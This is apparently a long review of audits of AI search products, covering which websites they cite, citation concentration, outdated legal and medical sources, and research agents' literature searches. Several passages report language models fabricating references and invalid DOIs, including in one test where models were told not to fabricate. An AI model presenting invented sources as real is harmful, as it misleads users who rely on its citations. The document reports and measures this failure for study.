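Experiments can isolate the effect of a source's name, but the links in an answer depend on the model's queries, the search index, the ranking and the final choice of sources. Audits of AI search products collect these links from thousands of answers. Some audits conclude that AI search favours popular websites and others that it favours obscure ones, mostly because they used different baselines for comparison.

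### Citations compared with the product's own search results

Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The records include the pages each model cited and the search results it received, which most auditors can't see. ChatGPT accounts for 84% of the conversations.

The models had very different search results to choose from. When they searched, ChatGPT received an average of 43 pages per user prompt, Grok 41, Claude 17 and DeepSeek 14. Ten websites supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's results and 32.3% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube led both and also ranked highly in DeepSeek's, but neither appeared in Claude's.

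On all four platforms, cited pages came from more popular sites, by Tranco rank, than retrieved pages did. The difference was clearest for links the models added without retrieving them, which made up at most about 5% of citations.

The team calls the better-ranked sites more authoritative, but Tranco rank measures only popularity. The comparison also doesn't account for relevance. If pages on popular sites answered the questions better, a model would cite them more often even if popularity had no effect on its choices. The experiments with identical content suggest that some of the difference comes from a preference for certain names, but the donated conversations can't show how much.

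Citations also understate how much the models use less popular sites. Depending on the platform and setting, 14–53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that the model had retrieved but not cited. On average, those uncited pages probably came from less popular sites than the cited ones. For example, an answer could take a growth rate from the lichen recalibration but link only to the famous review.

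An audit of citations also covers only the questions on which a model searched. When the team gave the models the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them, DeepSeek on 58%, Grok on 77% and Claude on 83%. The top ten sites supplied 47.8% of GPT's results, more than twice their share in the donated ChatGPT conversations. The test used OpenAI's API instead of the app, and 140 searches is a small sample, so it's hard to say which figure better describes ChatGPT.

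### Citations compared with ordinary search

Several audits compare AI search with Google, which most of its users would otherwise use. Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries through Google's ordinary search and five AI products in September 2025. Of the sites in Google's ordinary results, 89% were among the million most popular, compared with 81–86% for the AI products. Perplexity's Sonar cited less popular sites than the other products, with a median rank of 5,647, compared with 2,352 for Google's ordinary results.

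GPT-4o with search as an optional tool seemed to be an exception, with a median rank of 1,124. But that median excludes sites outside the top million, which were 19% of GPT-4o's sites and only 11% of Google's. GPT-4o had a slightly smaller share of sites in the top 1,000 (35%) than Google (38%). It also gave only 0.25 links per query on average, so its median is based on roughly 1,200 links, compared with about 47,000 for Google.

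*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found a similar pattern in December 2025, using 7,439 queries for which Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini all returned sources:

| Share from the 1,000 most popular sites | Google search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| First source listed | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

AI Overviews barely differ from ordinary search when all sources count equally. The difference is much larger for the first source, which matters because people pay most attention to the top of a list.

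The study also compared the three products' sources on the same queries, adjusting for each site's subject category and whether it blocked Google's AI crawler. The AI products still cited popular sites less often. The difference was largest for sites ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, which have many visitors but aren't necessarily widely known.

The AI products also cited government and education sites less often than ordinary search did. On questions about what individual members of Congress and losing candidates were known for, both products cited government sites such as congress.gov less often, and Gemini relied more on Fandom, a host for fan-written wikis, and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia.

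### Google and Bing as different baselines

The baseline for ordinary search also depends on the search engine. In a sample of 100 queries from the same study, Google's ordinary results were less similar to Bing's than they were, across the full set of queries, to those of AI Overviews or Gemini.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, compared six AI products with both search engines, using 55,936 queries built mostly from trending topics in the United States. These are the median Tranco ranks of the sites each one returned, from most to least popular:

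| Product | Median rank |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 |
| Google search | 746 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 |
| Bing search | 2,412 |
| Grok | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 3,805 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 3,912 |

The paper concludes that every AI product except ChatGPT returns less popular sites than traditional search. By median rank, this is true for Google but not for Bing, because Perplexity and AI Mode also returned more popular sites than Bing did. An audit that used only Bing for comparison would therefore find that three AI products returned more popular sites than search and three returned less popular ones.

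### A study that found the opposite

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Rise of AI Search*, which also compared AI Overviews with Google's ordinary results. AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most popular sites significantly more often than ordinary search did, and to less popular sites significantly less often. They ran 24,000 searches in 243 countries and territories in 2024 and 2025, which returned 2.8 million results.

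The three studies may conflict because they measured popularity differently. A different baseline can't explain the conflict, since all three compared AI Overviews with Google. The only popularity list among the paper's references is Cisco's, which counts DNS lookups, whereas the other two studies used Tranco. Those two found that AI Overviews used top-1,000 sites less often than Google did, but only by 4 and 1.3 points, so a different list could plausibly reverse the result. With 2.8 million results, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

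The location of the searches could matter too. Aral and colleagues sent English queries from almost every country, while the other two studies ran theirs mainly from the United States. If Google's ordinary results include more local sites than AI Overviews do, the sites in ordinary results will look less popular on a worldwide ranking. None of the three studies tested this.

Studies of AI Overviews also differ on the credibility of cited sources. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary search. But Xu (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found that the cited sites were more credible than the first-page results displayed with them. Nearly 30% of the cited sites didn't appear in those results. Changes at Google between the two studies, or the different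 queries they used, could explain the conflicting findings. Aral and colleagues took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which mainly covers news outlets, so their study provides little evidence about specialist sites.

### How AI search can favour and avoid popular sites at once

Except for Aral and colleagues' result, these findings are consistent with each other in the same way as those of the invented lichen audit. An AI product can collect pages from sites that are less popular than those on Google's first page, then cite the more popular of those sites.

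Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the sites AI Overviews used were missing from Google's first ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the first hundred. Chatbots send several queries for one question, which brings in pages that a search using the user's own wording wouldn't have returned.

None of the audits covered here measured both steps on the same questions, so this is an inference. Amani and colleagues studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, while the comparisons with Google mostly covered Google's own AI products.

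AI search usually shows more obscure sites than Google does, which is the comparison that matters to a user who has switched from Google. A developer trying to reduce popularity bias also needs to compare the cited pages with the retrieved pages, to see whether the model cites less popular sources once the search has found them.

### How concentrated the citations are

A product could avoid the world's most popular sites and still send most of its citations to a few others. Audits often measure this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

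G = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2 × *n*² × *m*)

Here *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the numbers of citations two sites receive, *n* is the number of sites, and *m* is the average number of citations per site. The sum counts every pair of sites twice, once in each order. A score of 0 means all sites receive the same number of citations, and a score near 1 means almost all citations go to a tiny fraction of the sites.

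Suppose four sites share 40 citations. If each receives 10, the Gini coefficient is 0. If one receives 37 and the others 1 each, the large site differs from each of the others by 36. The formula counts each of these three pairs twice, so the differences add up to 216, and the coefficient is 216 / (2 × 16 × 10), or 0.675.

Adding four sites with one citation each to the example of four equally cited sites lowers the largest share held by any site from 25% to 23%, but raises the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.41. Many rarely cited sites can therefore raise the coefficient even when the most cited sites hold a smaller share of citations.

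*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that the 20 most-cited news sites received 67.3% of news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. Yet Perplexity's citations were more unequally distributed than Google's, as measured by the Gini coefficient, because Perplexity cited 1,430 different news sites, many only once or twice, while Google cited 881.

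Three audits from 2026 show how widely the coefficient varies. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four products 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) tracked commercial queries from January to March. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, took 500 English search queries, translated them into Chinese and submitted both versions to Baidu and Google. Baidu rarely wrote an AI answer to an English query, so the team compared sources for only three of the four combinations:

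| Audit | Gini coefficient by product |
|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | ChatGPT 0.648, Gemini 0.595, Perplexity 0.563, Copilot 0.492 |
| *Don't Measure Once* | Google AI Mode 0.782, Gemini 0.723, ChatGPT 0.684, Perplexity 0.671 |
| Li and colleagues | Baidu in Chinese 0.895, Google in Chinese 0.500, Google in English 0.462 |

Coefficients can reasonably be compared only within the same audit. Asking more questions on the same topics usually raises the coefficient, because the most-cited sites keep gaining citations while new sites are added with one citation each. The coefficients also cover only sites cited at least once. Including the millions of sites that were never cited would push every coefficient close to 1.

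Baidu's most-cited site received 27.1% of its citations, while Google's received 6.6% in Chinese and 5.5% in English.

### A heavy head and a very long tail

Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations across the four products, while 59.1% of the 7,675 sites appeared only once. Wikipedia was cited most, with about 3.6% of all citations.

Government sites received 33% of the citations that went to the top 25, which the paper describes as a relatively strong reliance on official sources. This is consistent with the finding that AI products cite government sites less often than Google does, because the questions concerned politics, health and the environment, where ordinary search might have returned even more government pages.

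*Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) examined 131,514 citations in answers about 66 brands, written in 12 languages. Of the 21,033 sites cited, 3,863 (18%) received 80% of the citations. The other 17,170 averaged about 1.5 citations each. Wikipedia was the most-cited site in every language except Lithuanian, but its share never exceeded 5.7%.

The exact figures depend on what counts as one site. Żatuchin grouped subdomains that share a registered domain, such as Wikipedia's language editions, into one site. Without that grouping, there are 23,399 sites, and the 4,906 most cited account for 80% of the citations.

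The most-cited sites also vary by subject. In a separate set of answers about brands in Poland, four recruitment sites received a combined 637 citations, while Polish Wikipedia received 297. A site can dominate answers about one subject without being especially famous elsewhere, and a worldwide popularity ranking would not show this.

A little-known site is reasonably likely to be cited somewhere in AI search but unlikely to be cited regularly. For example, a paper that recalibrates lichen dating could be among the thousands of sources cited once, while a review article is cited whenever anyone asks about dating moraines.

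Whether AI search is more concentrated depends on what it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues found lower Gini coefficients, meaning less concentration, for all six AI products than for Google or Bing, although the difference was not statistically significant for every product. But *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that AI systems cited a narrower set of news outlets than audiences visited in 67–86% of countries. People reach news sites through bookmarks, apps and social media as well as search, so AI answers could be less concentrated than search results but more concentrated than what people read.

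### Sites that belong to the same company

Baidu's citations are highly concentrated largely because it cites its own services. Its most-cited sources included its encyclopedia, its question-and-answer site and its publishing platform, Baijiahao. Li and colleagues counted these as separate sites, so Baidu's total share was higher than the top site's 27.1%.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, found the same tendency at three Chinese companies. They put identical questions to ten AI products in March 2026 and measured how often each product cited sites belonging to its parent company or closely affiliated with it. For comparison, they measured how often the other products cited those same sites:

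| Product | Parent company | Share of citations to its own sites | Multiple of the other products' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | Baidu | 24.4% | 13.7 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 25.9% | 13.5 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 14.2% | 6.3 |

This is a better baseline than worldwide popularity because it shows how often other products cited the same sites on the same questions, but it can't show that companies promote their own sites deliberately. Baijiahao received 20% of Wenxin's citations and none from the other nine products, whose search indexes may lack its pages or be unable to reach them. If so, the large multiple would partly reflect that lack of access.

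Ownership seems to explain some of the concentration, but not all of it. The top 20 sites received 70.8% of Wenxin's citations and only 20.5% of DeepSeek's. Both products serve mainly Chinese users, but DeepSeek doesn't have a large group of its own websites to cite. The two also differ in their models and search systems, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of ownership.

The evidence on whether Google's AI products favor its own sites is harder to interpret. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found that AI Overviews cited google.com and YouTube more often than Google's ordinary search did, and that Gemini also cited YouTube more. However, the audit by Liu and colleagues found that YouTube was the most-cited site on Perplexity, which Google doesn't own. Google owns both AI Overviews and its ordinary search, so ownership alone can't explain why they differ. Google may treat its sites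 differently in the two products, or video may suit the way AI Overviews build answers.

### A research assistant with a citation-weighted index

Search tools for scientific papers can have a popularity bias built into their ranking. Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the institute's Semantic Scholar database and writes a report with references. According to a 2023 description quoted in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2025), the database's search "emphasizes direct title matches and highly-cited papers with recent publication dates".

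They asked Asta ten questions about the study of science, such as how well the h-index measures a researcher's impact, and repeated them four days later. In the first round, 56 of the 262 references (21.4%) had more than 100 citations, while 28 had none. The median for each question ranged from 4 to 62 citations. (The paper prints identical medians for the second round, although the references changed, so those are probably a copying error.)

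These medians are much lower than those of references that models wrote from memory, although the fields differ. A paper with a dozen citations, like the lichen recalibration, wouldn't be unusual in one of Asta's reports, so an index that favours highly cited papers evidently doesn't exclude obscure ones.

The study can't show whether Asta favours famous papers, because it has no comparison group. A specialist's reading list on the same questions might contain a larger or smaller share of highly cited work. The researchers also didn't compare the citation counts of the papers that Asta retrieved with those of the papers it cited.

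Asta's design could give well-cited papers an extra advantage. Asta extracts quotes from the passages it finds, and it can also cite papers mentioned in those quotes. A paper that many others mention can therefore enter a report even if the search didn't retrieve it. This may explain why half of the reports cited more papers than the search had marked as relevant. The researchers attribute the extra citations to an opaque selection step.

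The references also changed from one report to the next. Depending on the question, 34% to 95% of those in the first report appeared again in the second. A researcher who wants less familiar papers could run the same question more than once and combine the lists.

### What determines which sites appear

Some patterns clearly arise before the model chooses its sources. Claude couldn't have picked Reddit or YouTube from its search results, because neither appeared in them. The cause could be the search provider's index, a filter set by Anthropic, or a restriction imposed by the sites. The donated conversations show only the results that reached the model.

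Publishers' decisions also affect which sites are cited. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* identified 21 popular publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC, *Nature* and ScienceDirect, that appeared regularly in Google's ordinary results but never in Gemini's citations. All of them had told Google not to use their pages for Gemini. If the lichen recalibration were available only on one of these sites, Gemini couldn't cite it, however relevant it was.

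This accounts for part of Gemini's low share of popular sites, but blocking isn't a complete explanation. AI Overviews were also significantly less likely to cite sites that used the block, even though Google says it doesn't apply to them. Sites that use the block may also differ in ways that the study didn't measure, such as having paywalls.

Licensing deals, in which AI companies pay publishers for access to their material, are the least understood influence. They could increase how often a product cites those publishers, but none of these audits measures that effect. A high citation count for a licensed publisher wouldn't show that the deal caused it, because AI companies are likely to seek deals with publishers that are already prominent. Researchers would need to compare a publisher's citations before and after a deal with those of similar publishers that had no deal, preferably across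 several products.

The model's own effect on which sites are cited is easier to isolate. Researchers could give different models the same recorded search results and compare what they cite, then give one model results from different search indexes. Amani and colleagues sent the same prompts to all four companies' models, but each model wrote its own queries and used a different search system. They therefore compared whole products, and they caution that some of the behaviour may come from the surrounding software rather than the language models.

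## What users get when they need current or specialist sources

Popularity bias matters most when people need something newer or more specialized than the best-known source, as when a lawyer applies an amended statute or a doctor treats an uncommon disorder. They can run into four problems, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

A famous source may replace the right one, as when a retriever ranked President Abraham Lincoln's page first for a question about the jazz trombonist Abe Lincoln. Something similar can happen when a model writes its answer. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,493 answers from four Chinese AI search products. When only one of the cited pages mentioned a brand, the answer named that brand 2.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% when at least eleven pages did. Brands that many pages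 mention may also be more relevant, so this doesn't show that the answers were wrong. But users have little chance of seeing a specialist product that only one expert's page mentions.

A source may be genuine but out of date. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan. The 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer, which mostly affects the bladder. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this change to illustrate how outdated knowledge could lead a model to recommend a treatment that guidelines no longer support. A user who looked up the 2024 guideline would find a real document from an official body.

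A source that a model cites may not exist. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) found 35 fabricated references in literature reviews written by GPT-4o. Of these, 33 came with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to papers, and 21 of those DOIs led to an unrelated paper.

The right source may also be missing from a list that looks complete. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) reports a test of seven research agents. The best agent found an average of only about 10 of the 19 papers behind an expert review, although it invented none of its references.

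### Laws that have changed

Statutes are a hard test of whether a model uses the right version of a source, because the old and new versions share a name and most of their wording. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested five models on questions about German law. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions from successive versions of the same provisions, and legal experts kept 312 of its 697 attempts. The team picked provisions at random from six statutes to avoid textbook topics that models have probably seen often.

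Every question includes a date, and the answer depends on the version of the law in force on that date. For 115 questions, the law changed after November 2024, the knowledge cutoff the team set for this part of the test. In one of these, a tenant uses email in February 2025 to object to an eviction. The objection required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since then.

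The other 197 questions need an earlier version of the law. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. That was unlawful at the time, but an amendment that August made it lawful.

These are the percentages of fully correct outcomes and fully correct choices of version on the 115 questions about recent amendments:

| | ChatGPT-5.1, outcome | ChatGPT-5.1, version | Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, version |
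|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 40.0 | 13.9 | 24.3 | 5.2 |
| Web search | 47.0 | 16.5 | 63.5 | 55.7 |
| Retrieval filtered by date | 83.5 | 74.8 | 87.0 | 70.4 |

When answering from memory, neither model gave fully correct legal reasoning for any question. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time, but probably because many questions have only two possible answers, such as lawful or unlawful. It never replied that it lacked the information, while Claude did so 22 times. The instructions complicate this comparison because they required the models to answer only from the legal texts provided, and this test provided none. A model that followed them strictly would have declined every question.

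Web search helped Claude far more than ChatGPT. Both models could answer without searching, so ChatGPT may have relied on its memory more often.

Search can cause the opposite mistake on questions about earlier law. Prior and colleagues split their legal questions into those about the periods before and after October 2014. With web search, models scored 0.20–0.24 points higher on the later period than on the earlier one, on a scale from 0 to 1. No other setting produced a significant gap. The team thinks web search favours fresh content and so returns the current statute when the question concerns an older one.

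Scarcity could also explain the gap, since older versions of a statute may appear on fewer pages. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions of its statutes, so the team had to use a privately run website. Prior and colleagues call their evidence of recency bias mixed.

The proposed fix is a strict date filter. Software extracts the date from the question and removes every version of the law that was not in force then. The model names the relevant statute, and a dense retriever finds the closest passages among the remaining versions. Alternatively, the model picks provisions from the statute's table of contents. The two methods worked about equally well. Removing the date filter lowered accuracy substantially, so the gain doesn't come only from a clean collection of statutes.

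The filter also helped with earlier law. On questions about a single earlier provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time from memory, 64% with web search and 79–81% with filtered retrieval. DeepSeek V3.2 gained less, rising from 37% to 44–50%.

Ordinary users may benefit less than the tests suggest. All the test questions contained a date that software could extract, whereas a client may say only that something happened "before we moved". The retrieval system also searched the same collection of statutes that the questions came from, so the right version was always available. Even with the retrieval system, the models' reasoning was fully correct on only about half of the questions about recent amendments.

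### Medical guidelines that have changed

Newer models still make similar mistakes with medical guidelines. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared successive guidelines from the same organizations and turned the differences into 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible but wrong ones, and "I don't know".

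Without search, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the superseded one 15.1% and one of the other two 2.9%. About 84% of its wrong choices had therefore once been official recommendations, compared with 64% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are hard to spot because they come from real but outdated guidelines.

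Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines instead of dropping suddenly at each model's knowledge cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that models learn established guidelines better because other texts cite them more widely. This explanation fits the evidence on training frequency, but they didn't count how often each guideline appeared in training data.

When asked what an earlier edition had recommended, the models were only 25–54% as accurate as they were on current recommendations, so a bias toward old advice doesn't fully explain their errors. They seem to learn one version best and have trouble matching versions to years. Agent systems with search tools did not reliably help, with changes ranging from a 3% loss to a 14% gain.

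A model that finds the new guideline may still fail to apply it properly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline changes, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6% of cases, but included every relevant part of the change in only 77.9%.

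Most of these failures don't involve old advice. Qwen3-4B, the small model that the team studied most closely, fully applied 58.5% of the changes and kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. Many of its other failed answers left out a detail, such as which patients the recommendation covers. The outdated content may have come from the input, which included the old recommendation, rather than from the model's memory. The test therefore resembles a search that returns both editions of a guideline. Outdated content remained more often when the update changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) than when it added a new one (3.0%).

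### Why memory favours older sources and search favours newer ones

Older sources have had more time to collect mentions in the training data. Search works against this advantage because it can find pages that appeared after the model's cutoff and may rank newer pages higher.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested the second of these effects with false dates. Seven models each ranked 100 passages for a query. The researchers then labelled the top passage as published in 1926, the next in 1927, and so on down to 2025 for the last, left the text unchanged, and had the model rank the passages again. They measured how much newer the first ten places became:

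shift = (1/10) Σ (year after − year before)

The sum covers those ten places, which at first hold passages labelled 1926 to 1935, with an average year of 1930.5. A model that ranked only by date, newest first, would fill them with passages labelled 2016 to 2025, shifting the average by 90 years. The actual shifts ranged from 0.8 years for Qwen2.5-72B to 4.8 for Llama 3 8B. Each place in the original ranking corresponds to one year, so the passages in Llama's new top ten had originally ranked about tenth on average, compared with between fifth and sixth for the original top ten.

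The effect is therefore modest, and this method may overstate it. The top ten start with the oldest dates, so any reshuffling makes them look newer, even if the model ignores dates. A second test avoids part of this problem. The researchers gave four open models pairs of passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant, then dated each model's preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025. This reversed up to 25% of the preferences on average. In the ranking test, larger models were generally less affected. All seven models tested are now old.

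Real citations also tend to be recent. Zhen and colleagues studied Chinese AI search products and measured the age of the cited pages that had publication dates. The products evidently adjust to how time-sensitive a question is. The median age was 18 days for the most time-sensitive questions, 52 days for moderately sensitive ones and still only 101 days for the least sensitive.

These ages don't prove that the products favour new pages over equally good old ones, because the researchers had no matching figures for the pages the products could have cited. The questions were designed to study brand visibility, a subject on which websites publish constantly. The analysis also left out undated pages, which may be older. The researchers work for a company with a commercial interest in how AI search selects its sources.

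Whether a preference for newer pages helps depends on the question. For the tenant's email in 2025, a model answering from memory is likely to give the old rule, while a fresh web page is likely to give the right one. For the blood sample in 2017, the fresh page gives the wrong rule. A model could overlook the two-year-old lichen recalibration whether it answers from memory or searches the web, because the recalibration is too new to have many mentions in the training data and too old to benefit from a preference for fresh pages. However, none of these studies tested searches for scholarly papers.

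Search works best when the new information is prominent. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) asks about major news events that happened after the models were trained. Accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model, the software around it and the number of searches allowed. On *LiveBrowseComp*, which excludes widely reported events, the best agent scored below 50%. The questions also differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to prominence.

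### Less familiar disorders, countries and languages

Specialist subjects can be hard for a model even when nothing has changed recently. Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders. They chose depression because it is widely known and heavily researched, binge eating disorder as an intermediate case, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, as the least familiar. They then looked up all 176 references:

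| Disorder | Fabricated | Real, with errors | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4 (6%) | 23 (34%) | 41 (60%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 17 (28%) | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 14 (29%) | 24 (50%) | 10 (21%) |

Fabrication was not consistently more common when the topic within a disorder was narrower. For binge eating disorder, 46% of the references were fabricated in a review of digital treatments, compared with 17% in a general overview. For body dysmorphic disorder, the rate was lower in the specialized review, at 24% compared with 32% in the general overview.

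The comparison uses only six responses, one for each prompt. The statistical tests treated references in the same response as independent, but they are not, because a response with one invented paper may be more likely to contain others. This makes the differences look more certain than they are. Their direction does match the larger studies of citation counts.

Newer models still invent specialist references when they can't search. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for papers from 2020 or later on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Although told not to fabricate anything, the models fabricated 28% of the 300 references. The rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. Asking for recent work may explain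 part of this, and the study can't show how much the specialty itself matters because it had no comparison group from a familiar field.

Models also seem to give more invalid DOIs when users ask for papers about poorer countries. *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* (2025) tested four small or older models by asking for papers on how people seek and use information in each of ten countries. Three of the models gave invalid DOIs in roughly 80–87% of cases for India, Kenya and Bangladesh. Rates were lower for the five richest countries, with two models below 50%. Rates also rose sharply for papers dated to the 2020s, reaching 65–75% even for the richer countries. The study applies its results to "lower-income countries", but India, Kenya and Bangladesh are lower-middle-income, and it tested no countries from the poorest group.

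A citation with an invalid DOI may still refer to a real paper. Journals in poorer countries often don't register DOIs, and a model that must supply one may add a false identifier to a real paper. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*, Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 across academic disciplines, not countries. They found invalid DOIs much more often in the humanities than in the natural sciences (89% against 62%), although the rates of fabricated papers were similar (23% and 27%). The models probably know less about research on Bangladesh than on Germany, but the DOI figures can't show how many more papers they invent for Bangladesh.

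There is even less evidence on less-used languages. *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use* compared chatbot answers to questions about autism in the United States, England and Türkiye. Gemini gave an average of 7.4 references per answer in the United States, 5.8 in England and 2.6 in Türkiye, and the share from sites ending in .org, .gov or .edu fell from 74% to 62%. But Copilot gave more references in Türkiye (1.5) than in the United States (0.8), and ChatGPT gave none in any of the three countries. Turkish has tens of millions of speakers, so these results are weak evidence about languages with much less written material.

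### Finding a complete set of specialist papers

A research agent can avoid inventing references and still miss much of the specialist literature. Romanov and colleagues tested seven agents against a 2006 review of how calcium binds to troponin C, a protein that helps heart muscle contract. The review took its measurements from 19 papers, some from the 1980s. Each agent made five attempts to find up to 20 original papers published before 2005 and extract the same measurements.

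Claude Opus 4.8 found 53.7% of the 19 papers on average, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.9% and Edison, a specialist literature-search agent, with 29.5%. Results varied greatly between attempts, with Opus finding between 7 and 14 of the papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 1 and 7. Qwen3.7-Plus fabricated 45% of its references and GLM-5.2 fabricated 29%, while the other five agents fabricated none.

Some of the missing papers may have been unavailable to the agents, since 37% of the real papers they cited were not freely accessible. The 19 papers are also one review's selection. Opus listed about 21 papers per attempt, so roughly half of its list was outside the review. Some of those papers may have been equally suitable, but they would earn no credit in the test.

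Romanov and colleagues don't compare the citation counts of the papers the agents found with those of the papers they missed. Popularity bias is a plausible cause of the gaps, but so are old terminology, poor scans and closed access.

### What a user can do

Giving the model the right documents helped most in these tests. With the papers attached, GPT-5.5 correctly extracted 95.7% of the measurements and experimental details when following an expert's instructions, and 90.3% on a smaller set when following its own. When it also had to find the papers, the figure was 37.1%, mostly because it had no data from the papers it missed. The same approach works for law if the user supplies the version in force on the relevant date, which the date filter in effect did automatically.

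A user who doesn't have the documents can at least add a time cue, such as a year, because models in the earlier news test searched more often when a question contained one. The cue doesn't guarantee that the model finds the right source, and it could lead the model to the wrong version of the law if the question is about earlier law.

When a model has both old and new guidance, telling it to prioritize the revised evidence helps slightly. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, this instruction reduced outdated content in Qwen3-4B's answers from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. It had no clear effect on how often the model applied the whole change. In the earlier tests on invented facts, asking an agent to look for evidence against its leading answer helped most models more than this instruction helped Qwen3-4B.

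The neurocritical care test showed that telling a model not to fabricate references isn't enough. Users still need to look up each title and its authors in a bibliographic database. A working DOI proves little unless it leads to the paper named in the reference. A missing DOI is a mild warning, since the rates Seifi and Seyfi report imply that about 45% of references without an identifier were fabricated, compared with 20% of those with one. Even a fully correct reference may not support the claim beside it. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49% of the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines were fully correct, but it didn't check whether they were relevant, so it describes this figure as an upper limit on their reliability.

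Repeating a request helps in different ways depending on the task. For finding papers, it makes sense to combine the lists from every attempt. The best of five attempts by Opus found 14 of the 19 troponin papers, so the five together must have found at least that many. Keeping only the papers that appear in several lists would probably discard the obscure ones.

Agreement between answers is more useful for checking facts in papers that the user already has. Romanov and colleagues had seven models assess whether ten papers met various reporting standards, and compared the results with the judgments on which two human reviewers agreed. When a model gave the same answer in all five attempts, that answer matched the reviewers' judgment 93.2% of the time. When the attempts split four to one, the majority answer matched only 65.0% of the time, so even one different answer was a good reason to read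 the paper. A majority vote of five different models matched the reviewers 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for five attempts by the same model.

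## Effects on which research is read and cited

A model's suggestion changes the scientific record only if a researcher reads or cites the suggested paper. In experiments, models suggest papers with far more citations than the ones human authors choose, by people further from the researcher's own circle. Evidence from published papers is less consistent, and one of the largest studies of reference lists found no shift towards highly cited work.

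### The feedback argument

Suppose a researcher asks a model what to read on lichen dating, and the model recommends the famous review, which the researcher then cites in a new paper. Developers later train another model on that paper, and the new model is slightly more likely to name the review. Some scholarly search engines also favour highly cited papers, so the extra citation can raise the review's ranking before anyone trains a new model, while the recalibration gains nothing at any of these steps.

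Whether the gap between two papers widens depends on how strongly new citations favour the leader. In an invented example, papers with 100 and 10 citations share the next 100. If authors cite them in proportion to their counts, the papers get about 91 and 9, and the ratio stays near 10 to 1. Now suppose each paper's weight is its count to the power 1.5:

leader's share = 100<sup>1.5</sup> / (100<sup>1.5</sup> + 10<sup>1.5</sup>) = 1,000 / 1,031.6 ≈ 0.97

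The two papers then get about 97 and 3 citations, and the ratio of their citation totals rises to about 15 to 1. After another 100 citations, it reaches about 20 to 1. The exponent of 1.5 is illustrative and doesn't come from any measurement.

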